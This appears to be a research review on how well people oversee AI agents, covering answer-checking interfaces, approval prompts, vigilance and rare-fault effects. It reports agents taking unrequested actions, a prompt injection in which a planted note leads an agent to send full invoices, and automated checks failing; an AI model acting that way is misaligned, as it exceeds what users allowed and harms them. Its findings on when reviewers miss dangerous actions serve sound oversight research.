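For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the transcript. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot, with the evidence highlighted. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it hadn't found enough information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Reviewers could also open the original website.

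Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original. They had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The study reports effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

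| Measure | Effect of the new interface (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The interval for this difference includes zero, so it could be due to chance. The interval for the difference in how confident people felt barely excludes zero, and this was one of several comparisons.

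Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or by two judgments out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out where those two came from:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Mean confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
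| Mean confidence when approving a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The catch rate was 54% with both interfaces. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence could matter more in practice. With the original interface, people were much less confident when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a correct one. A manager could have sent the low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer and probably found some of the missed errors. With the new interface, people were about equally confident whether the answer they approved was wrong or correct, so that check would have been nearly useless. But each interface had only 11 missed errors, and a larger study might find a smaller change.

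The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. The ticks were easy to see, and they repeated the agent's claims, including the false ones. One participant reasoned that the results must be correct because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

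Some of the errors were also omissions, which highlighted evidence doesn't reveal. For one question, the agent had to name the members of Apple's board who hadn't held top executive posts at their companies when they joined. It named Susan Wagner but missed Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar. A reviewer could confirm everything about Wagner and still approve an incomplete answer. Several participants worried about this, and one said they were trusting the agent to do a complete search but "can't really check that".

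### Reopening the pages the agent used

HANSEL, the system Zhang and colleagues tested, gives reviewers the web pages themselves instead of a description. The researchers first went through 96 transcripts by hand and found that only a quarter of the steps were needed to trace or check the answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation.

HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages, then reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place and marks the evidence in red. The pages are live, so the reviewer can change the search. In one example, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park, a different city. The reviewer could correct the location and keep the student filter and price order that the agent had set.

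Fourteen people checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that had links to the agent's sources. The step-by-step log was available with both. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so when the agent was wrong, they had to find the error and fix it.

| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time on correctly answered tasks | 168 s | 130 s |
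| Correct answers submitted overall | 75.0% (42 of 56) | 82.1% (46 of 56) |
| When the agent was right | 89.3% (25 of 28) | 96.4% (27 of 28) |
| When the agent was wrong | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Mean confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving was significant, and it was nearly the same when the researchers included the tasks people got wrong. Participants also reported less effort. The difference in accuracy wasn't significant in such a small study.

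The 60.7% and 67.9% are rates of correct answers, so someone who noticed that the agent was wrong but submitted another wrong answer scored the same as someone who noticed nothing. People may therefore have caught more of the agent's errors than these figures show. Part of any real gain with HANSEL might also come from easier repairs, since it lets people fix a search on the spot.

People using the ordinary display often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser, which took time but gave them an independent check. With HANSEL, they completed half of their correctly answered tasks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 on the ordinary display. This probably explains much of the time saved, but it also makes people more dependent on HANSEL's choice of pages. In a separate test, HANSEL found only 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence.

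A page that the agent should have opened but didn't won't be there either. If the agent answered from memory without using any web page, though, HANSEL has nothing to display, and the reviewer can see that the answer has no support.

The rise in confidence was large and statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues report a single average for all answers, so it isn't clear whether people became more confident when they were wrong, as they did in the Microsoft study. But some participants accepted an answer after seeing that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without checking whether it had taken them correctly.

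### What people liked and what helped them

HANSEL's users rated it 4.00 out of 5 for helping them identify problems in the agent's answer, compared with 2.57 for the ordinary display. But when the agent was wrong, they submitted only two more correct answers out of 28. HANSEL did make the work feel easier, and users may have been rating that. An employer who relied on the rating would overestimate how many more errors reviewers catch with HANSEL.

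In the Microsoft team's second study, people's overall preferences also differed from their views on which display would help them check answers. They ranked the full Magentic-UI interface last for overall preference, with an average rank of 3.00. The eight people who also ranked the displays for checking put it first, with an average rank of 2.00, because of its detail. The study can't show whether it was the best display for checking, because nobody judged those answers with the full interface alone.

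On average, the specification came first for both preference and accuracy, and the flowchart did worst of the three summaries on both. But at least one person ranked the specification last, and at least one ranked the flowchart first.

More worryingly, Palod and colleagues found that people accepted 87% of answers when they rated the AI's full reasoning helpful and 36% when they rated it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct less often when they rated it helpful (56% versus 67%). Explanations that argued only for the answer were rated helpful most often (83%) but didn't lead to the highest accuracy. People may have rated an explanation helpful because it convinced them, so the rating is a poor guide to whether the explanation should have convinced them.

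The format reviewers prefer can also be the one that helps them most. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students who checked maths solutions as a graph were the most accurate and also gave their format the highest rating for helping them find errors. Everything they needed to find those errors was on the screen. With a web agent, the fact that exposes an error may be on a page the agent never opened, in which case a clearer display of the pages it did open won't help.

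### When the standard of correctness changes

All of these accuracy scores depend on a fixed right answer, but people often decide what they want while looking at the result. In the Microsoft team's first study, some participants added items to their food order after seeing the menu. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes on the site, noticed that one was missing and decided that five was "probably good enough". Of the three participants who noticed that aquarium prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

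An agent's assumptions can also set the standard for a correct answer without anyone choosing that standard. Magentic-UI's agent consistently assumed that a family visiting the Seattle Children's Museum lived in Washington State, and that a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium didn't. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium makes residents tick a box, and the agent took the easier route each time. Participants liked seeing such assumptions listed because they could then object to them. Several wanted to edit the list and have the agent redo the work.

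*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this kind of change "criteria drift". In its study, nine developers graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often that happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they came across a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of. One participant said "it's hard to know until you see it."

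Many tools for checking AI-written evaluations nevertheless require people to state their criteria at the start, as *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out.

Adding a criterion after seeing a new mistake usually makes a review better. Relaxing a criterion because the AI keeps failing it is riskier, since a worse AI then gets an easier test. Both changes look like a reviewer's opinion in the final labels. A tool could distinguish the two by having reviewers write down their criteria before they see any output and recording each later change with a reason.

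Forcing people to keep their original criteria would cause a different problem, because they would sometimes have to give grades they disagree with. One developer twice failed an output they thought was acceptable, just to stay consistent with their earlier grades. *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests that reviewers regrade earlier outputs when their criteria change, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme partway through grading.

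## Do people catch dangerous actions in approval prompts?

An approval takes effect immediately, so reviewers can't take a second look as they can with a finished answer. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, only about one in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command.

### What developers see, and how often

Most approval prompts consist of a command and a question. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, prints the command under the question "Would you like to run the following command?"

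How often a prompt appears depends on the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares the rules that six programming agents apply to their built-in file tools. Three ask before changing a file in the project folder, and the other three do not. Shell commands have separate rules and add many more prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

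A developer can approve a dangerous command because they didn't read it, or because its text, such as "python3 setup.py", didn't show the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a set of test cases that pairs each dangerous task with a safe one. The request and the command are the same in both, but the command runs a different tool. A person who sees only the command can't tell the two tasks apart, so their sensitivity (d') on these cases is zero however carefully they read.

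### Anthropic's experiment

In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers did programming work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a command that was clearly dangerous as written. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

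Anthropic reports that 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Its automated check, the AI model that reviews actions in "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed (about 5%), so also requiring a person's approval would have stopped very few more.

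With this many testers, the 13.6% figure is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. It is less clear whether developers would do equally badly in their own work.

### Would developers do better on their own code?

The testers would probably have caught more dangerous actions, at least somewhat more, if they had been working on their own projects. Some may have assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who reasoned this way may have read the command, understood it and approved it anyway. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

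It also isn't clear how well the testers could judge a command. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article and "paid developers" in the caption of its chart.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. It also chose the commands used in the study, which could have affected the result. In an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic also warned in that article that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The two articles are compatible if most people don't review carefully.

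Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their sensitivity (d'), or how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones, is unknown. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their d' was about 0.8. If they refused safe commands as often as dangerous ones, 13.6% of the time, it was zero. In the earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so its high catch rate didn't come from blocking everything.

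The study used one design of prompt, so it can't show how much of the problem a better design would solve.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But developers chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

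### Do repeated prompts wear people down?

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people getting worse at catching dangerous commands as the session goes on.

That may be right, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people. Testers who had reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others, or their tasks may have produced more prompts. A fairer test would randomly assign people to see the command after 10 prompts or after 50, and have everyone work through all 50.

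Even if the whole decline was real, it explains little of the overall result. Testers blocked only 17% of the commands that came early, and if they had kept to that rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143.

People may approve dangerous actions out of a habit they formed with browser warnings and consent boxes. Psychologists call a weakening response to something repeated "habituation", and security researchers have studied it in both settings for years. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell as evidence that people accept consent boxes by rule of thumb when they look like familiar boilerplate. They also cite Akhawe and Felt's large field study (2013), which found that the effectiveness of a browser warning depends strongly on its design. Habituation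 is therefore partly a design problem. Most approval prompts look the same whether the command lists files or deletes them, which is probably one of the worst designs for keeping people alert.

Developers recognise some of this in themselves. Among the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully
- 33.6% said they skim them
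- 20.6% said they approve by default
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time

In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers stopped a clearly dangerous command. If nearly half had read every prompt carefully, more should have stopped it, unless many thought it harmless in a test environment. People may also overestimate how careful they are. The share who have become less careful may be an underestimate, according to the survey report.

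In ordinary use, people approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article and 97% in August. These rates don't establish habituation, because most commands are safe. They also exclude commands that run without a prompt, since many users have written rules that allow whole classes of command.

### Telling reviewers to look for evidence

Better instructions are an easy remedy, and a language-testing team has tried them on people who review AI alerts. The conference talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes this work on the Duolingo English Test, an online exam whose results count towards university admissions and visas. Software flags typing patterns that suggest a candidate is copying a text, and trained proctors check the flagged part of the recording.

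The team published its experiments in October 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*. It attached made-up alerts to old sessions in which nobody had cheated, then gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors regularly scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks, but they upheld half of the made-up alerts.

The team then rewrote the guidelines without changing the software or the screen. The new version described alerts as preliminary and the proctor as the final decision-maker. It also required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert.

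| | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are calculated from the rejection rates, treating a fabricated alert as the faulty item. Proctors became more willing to reject alerts in general, and they also seem to have become better at telling fabricated alerts from genuine ones. But the paper compares two consecutive studies rather than randomly assigned groups, so the sessions may have differed, or the proctors may have improved for other reasons.

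The new guidelines also let more cheating through. If missed cheating and false accusations count equally, the guidelines reduce total mistakes only when more than 16% of alerts are false. An exam company might accept the guidelines even below that level, because someone falsely accused can lose a university place.

This remedy depends on reviewers having evidence to check. Proctors had the video, but a developer who sees one line of code would have to open the script it runs. Proctors also read guidelines during their training, whereas developers would see the same sentence on every approval prompt and might soon stop reading it too.

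### Do people check more when there are fewer prompts?

The usual remedy for habituation is to interrupt people less. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder but blocks its network access by default. The company says this cut permission prompts by 84% (InfoQ, 2026). The figure doesn't show whether developers catch more of the dangerous commands in the prompts that remain.

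Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this more directly. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other 7, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

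One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Every action prompted | AI check first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
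| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when prompted about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The AI check removed nearly half of the prompts and kept the ones that mattered, but people still blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. That drop could easily be due to chance.

People who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32, after adjustment). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by setting the rules, though the study didn't test this. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't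 fully randomised.

These results don't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts in daily work. People spent only about two minutes on the decisions, too little time for much fatigue. Some may also have approved actions they hadn't requested because they welcomed the extra help. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but approving it was hardly a mistake.

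Yan's AI check is also the closest to a test of ranking prompts by stakes, because it kept most routine actions off the screen. In a fuller version, a trivial action would run without a prompt and a dangerous one would require more than a click. Lee argues for matching effort to stakes in this way but gives no comparison of approval prompts designed like that. As of April 2026, none of the 21 agents in the survey of production systems used this kind of screening.

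*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

### Explaining what the action would do

A prompt can also describe the result of an action in plain language. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note among the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report.csv" and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a normal prompt gives no sign of a problem.

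The redesigned prompt quotes the user's original restriction, lists the agent's earlier steps and explains that the file was built from the full invoices. It doesn't state whether this breaks the restriction. A separate program generates the explanation from a record of the agent's actions, because the agent's own account might be wrong.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four prompts.

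| Prompt | Harmful requests blocked | Sound requests blocked | Sensitivity (d') | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Exact command details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Details, restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence explained | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33 s |

The sensitivity figures, calculated from the published rates, suggest that more information helped people tell harmful requests from sound ones and didn't just make them refuse more often.

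Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of the explanation alone. With the explanation, the adjusted approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the explanation may not have helped at all. When harmful requests depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each prompt.

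The volunteers had no other work to do while reviewing, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. This probably explains much of why they blocked 45% of harmful requests even with the simplest prompt, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6%. A developer in the middle of other work may not read a longer prompt. The explained version took 17 seconds longer to read than the short one, or about 14 extra minutes over 50 prompts. A team could save much of that time by showing the explained version only for risky actions, but nobody has tested this.

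The explanations in the study were also always correct. In separate tests, the program behind them missed about 11% of violations. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include wrong and incomplete explanations, to see whether people notice.

### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may well, since a plan describes the work in ordinary language and appears once, while permission requests appear repeatedly.

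But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, so a developer may reject it because they prefer another design. The 39% therefore does not measure how often people spot dangerous actions. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people trusted flawed plans as well as sound ones.

Reviewing a plan also misses dangers that arise only after the user approves it. In the invoice example, the agent would have planned to send the totals to the auditor, and the user would have been right to approve. The agent went wrong later, when it read the malicious note.

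Reviewers could instead check the agent's work partway through. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, but this preference doesn't show that they caught more errors. Lee suggests that programming agents should list their assumptions and pause after each meaningful piece of work. Experienced users already seem to be moving away from single approvals. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they let the agent run for longer but interrupt it more often, though it is unknown whether they interrupt at the right moments.

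Some approvals could wait until the work is done, if the user can still undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, YoloFS held the changes for the user to decide on. The user still has to spot the harmful changes in that final review, and the tests didn't measure how often users do. Undoing changes also can't help with a leaked password, so an agent still has to be stopped before it sends data elsewhere.

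## Why do reviewers miss more when problems are rare and work is long?

Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, and such commands are also rare in ordinary work. Psychologists have studied the effects of long sessions and rare targets for decades, mostly with people watching dials or searching images. Both make people miss more, but the remedies differ.

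### Long watches

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a clock-like pointer and reported its occasional double steps. Mackworth's participants noticed fewer signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. A banner telling operators to stay alert would therefore probably achieve little. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

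The decline can also start sooner. Trained lifeguards get markedly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within 10 minutes of continuous watching, according to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963 one team concluded that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while another found that they became less sensitive, meaning worse at telling signals from non-signals. Some researchers later suggested that reluctance matters more when events come slowly, and that sensitivity falls when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate suggest a simpler explanation, that people stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones, which can look in the calculations like both lower sensitivity and greater reluctance. The cause matters to designers because telling operators to flag more readily might correct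 reluctance but won't help those who have stopped looking.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that these experiments mostly used brief signals, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. So watching an agent's actions scroll past is more like Mackworth's test, while working through a queue of alerts is more like reading mammograms.

### Rare targets

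People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each image stays in view. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment with 141 people in enough detail to separate skill from readiness to report a target.

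| | Targets in 50% of images | Targets in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found (minus false alarms) | 58% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The last two rows are calculated from the averages above them. People were about equally good at telling the two kinds of image apart, but they needed stronger evidence before they reported a target.

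*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and suggests that this pattern is typical. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them (a difference of 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, so the true average shift may be smaller. Few of the experiments used base rates below 1%, but many AI monitoring queues probably have rates that low.

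People may also give up searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or get into the habit of pressing the "nothing here" button. A reviewer could similarly read less of each transcript. Making people wait before they respond has reduced the effect in the laboratory.

Response bias doesn't explain every result. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets when targets were rare. If they had become more reluctant to report targets, they should also have raised fewer false alarms, but they didn't. False alarms were uncommon throughout, though, which makes a drop harder to detect. Because the search was continuous, the study may be a better guide to watching an agent live than experiments with separate images.

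### Is it wrong to become more reluctant?

Becoming more reluctant is sensible if the only aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. In the signal detection model, the cutoff that minimises the total cost of mistakes is:

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

Here p is the base rate and ln is the natural logarithm. If 2% of items are faulty, d' is 2 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best c is about 1.95, and a reviewer who uses it catches only 17% of the faults. Flagging more readily would catch more faults, but the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra catches.

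If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best c is 0. The same reviewer would then catch 84% of the faults and flag 16% of the sound items. Reviewers may therefore miss rare faults partly because they weigh both mistakes equally when their employer doesn't. Paying more for rare targets is one way to change this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the effect in a laboratory search task.

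### Feedback can make the problem worse

When faults are rare, people who are told after every item whether they were right learn to expect no faults, because nearly all of that feedback confirms that a sound item was sound. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards reluctance in experiments with feedback after every item than in those without it.

The tendency to miss more problems when they are rare can disappear without feedback. In one set of experiments on recognising cancerous blood cells, both novices and experts became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when such cells were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead started putting milder cases in the rare category.

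Many people who review AI outputs rarely learn whether they were right, so they might show a weaker effect than Wolfe's participants did, or gradually start flagging trivial problems. Laboratory results can't show which will happen in a particular queue, so an employer has to measure it.

### Inserting known faults

An employer can do that with seeded errors in the normal queue, and the extra faults may also make reviewers expect more of them.

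Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without it. People became readier to report a target and stayed that way when targets became rare again. Other researchers have used false feedback, for example by telling people they had missed a target when there was none. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An employer who lied to reviewers this way would also probably lose their trust once they found out.

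*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to AI work. On a medical labelling app, 290 people judged whether images of white blood cells showed "blasts", which are cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback only on those. Blasts made up 20% of these images for about half of the participants and 50% for the rest. They made up 20% of the remaining images for everyone.

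With the 20% mix, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. With the 50% mix, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, which looks more like a change in response bias than an improvement in skill. Prize money may have caused this change as much as expectation did, because prizes depended only on the images with known answers, and flagging cells readily was rewarded when half of those images showed blasts.

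Epping and colleagues got a better result by correcting the answers afterwards. Some participants used a slider to estimate how likely each cell was to be a blast. Software adjusted each person's estimates by comparing them with the known answers, averaged the adjusted estimates of nine people, and then adjusted the average in the same way. The last step was essential because some averages were still far too low. About 75% of the images that the group rated 29% to 43% likely to be blasts were blasts. In the group with the 20% mix, the fully corrected averages missed about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy cells. A majority vote based on nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts.

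Voting can even make things worse when faults are very rare. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of the cells were blasts and the average student missed 51% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of faults, the chance that at least two out of three catch a given fault is:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 ≈ 35%

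Hiring more reviewers and taking a vote therefore helps only if each of them is more likely than not to catch the fault.

Inserted items also take time to review. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 transcripts are faulty. To raise the share of faulty transcripts to 10%, an employer would have to add about 106 faulty ones to each 1,000. To reach 50%, the share Epping and colleagues used among their known images, it would have to add 990, nearly doubling the work. Adding a few dozen might be enough to estimate roughly what share of faults reviewers catch, but probably not to change what they expect.

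Evidence from screening jobs is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images didn't improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each image, though this doesn't rule out a gain over a single reader. Airport security uses "threat image projection", which adds pictures of weapons or other threats to X-ray images of bags. Mitchell and colleagues cite two studies of it as a precedent for planting errors in AI output, but both concern using it to measure screeners' performance, not to help them miss less.

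### Monitoring AI agents as they work

Recent experiments with AI agents also suggest that people become alert after a visible failure and then relax. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a check on the screen, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

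People found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). They fixed 12 of the 24 that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that had one correct task in between. The difference was statistically significant, but the 11 tasks came from six people, and some faults were much harder than others. Across all positions, people did no better after seeing a visible failure (40%) than before (39%). Alertness may therefore wear off within a single task, but a larger study is needed to test this.

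Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw how well their first three solutions had done. This feedback may explain the improvement, but participants had also had more practice by then, and the study had no group without feedback.

People rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks in which they missed the fault. Their eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably reveal a miss either. People who fixed the fault spent almost twice as long on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though part of that time went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A tool that treats constant activity as a sign of careful review could therefore rank reviewers who miss faults above those who fix them.

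*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes people working with teams of AI agents during three real experiments. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These percentages don't measure the human's catch rate, because other agents were also checking and may have found some errors first.

None of these studies tests people over a long session in which faults are rare. In the coding study, two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, and people worked with the agent instead of just watching it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched recordings of an agent using websites and could pause them to intervene. Researchers could adapt this method by showing participants several hours of recordings with one or two harmful actions in them and varying their breaks.

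### Eight tutors over a semester

How people feel about the work may also affect how carefully they do it. The tutors Faas and colleagues followed for three months had a manageable workload and could decide how to do the work, but still came to find the reviewing tedious. They said the conversations were repetitive, they couldn't tell whether their comments changed the AI assistant, and they had little contact with the students or one another.

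In week 9 the researchers added five features to the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Made the work more stimulating |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted them more often |
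| Revised instructions for the assistant | Welcome, but tutors wanted continuous changes |
| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Did little for contact, since students couldn't reply |

Ratings of how well tutors understood their goals and performance rose for all but one tutor. Ratings of contact with others stayed the same or fell for all but one, despite the sense of community. Faas and colleagues suspect that the sharing page made tutors notice what they had been missing. The study had eight people, three weeks of use and no comparison group, so the ratings can't show what caused either change.

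The tutors also had no agreed standard. One realised they had judged the same issue in opposite ways in different chats. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but that somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

The popular filter could even make tutors catch fewer bad explanations, but the study didn't count how many they caught. Tutors used the filter to find the most interesting conversations, and dull ones can also contain wrong explanations. Giving each tutor some random conversations as well would reduce this risk.

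### Does overseeing AI wear down the skills it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer's ability declines as well as their attention. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does the routine work, people get less practice, so they are least prepared for the unusual cases in which they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think current agent products make this worse by asking for frequent approvals without helping people think.

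The evidence that using AI erodes reviewers' skills is mostly indirect. A study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raised the possibility that doctors become less skilled at colonoscopy after exposure to AI. Looking for abnormalities is fairly close to reviewing, but the study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. There is also early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but using less mental effort during a task doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to do it.

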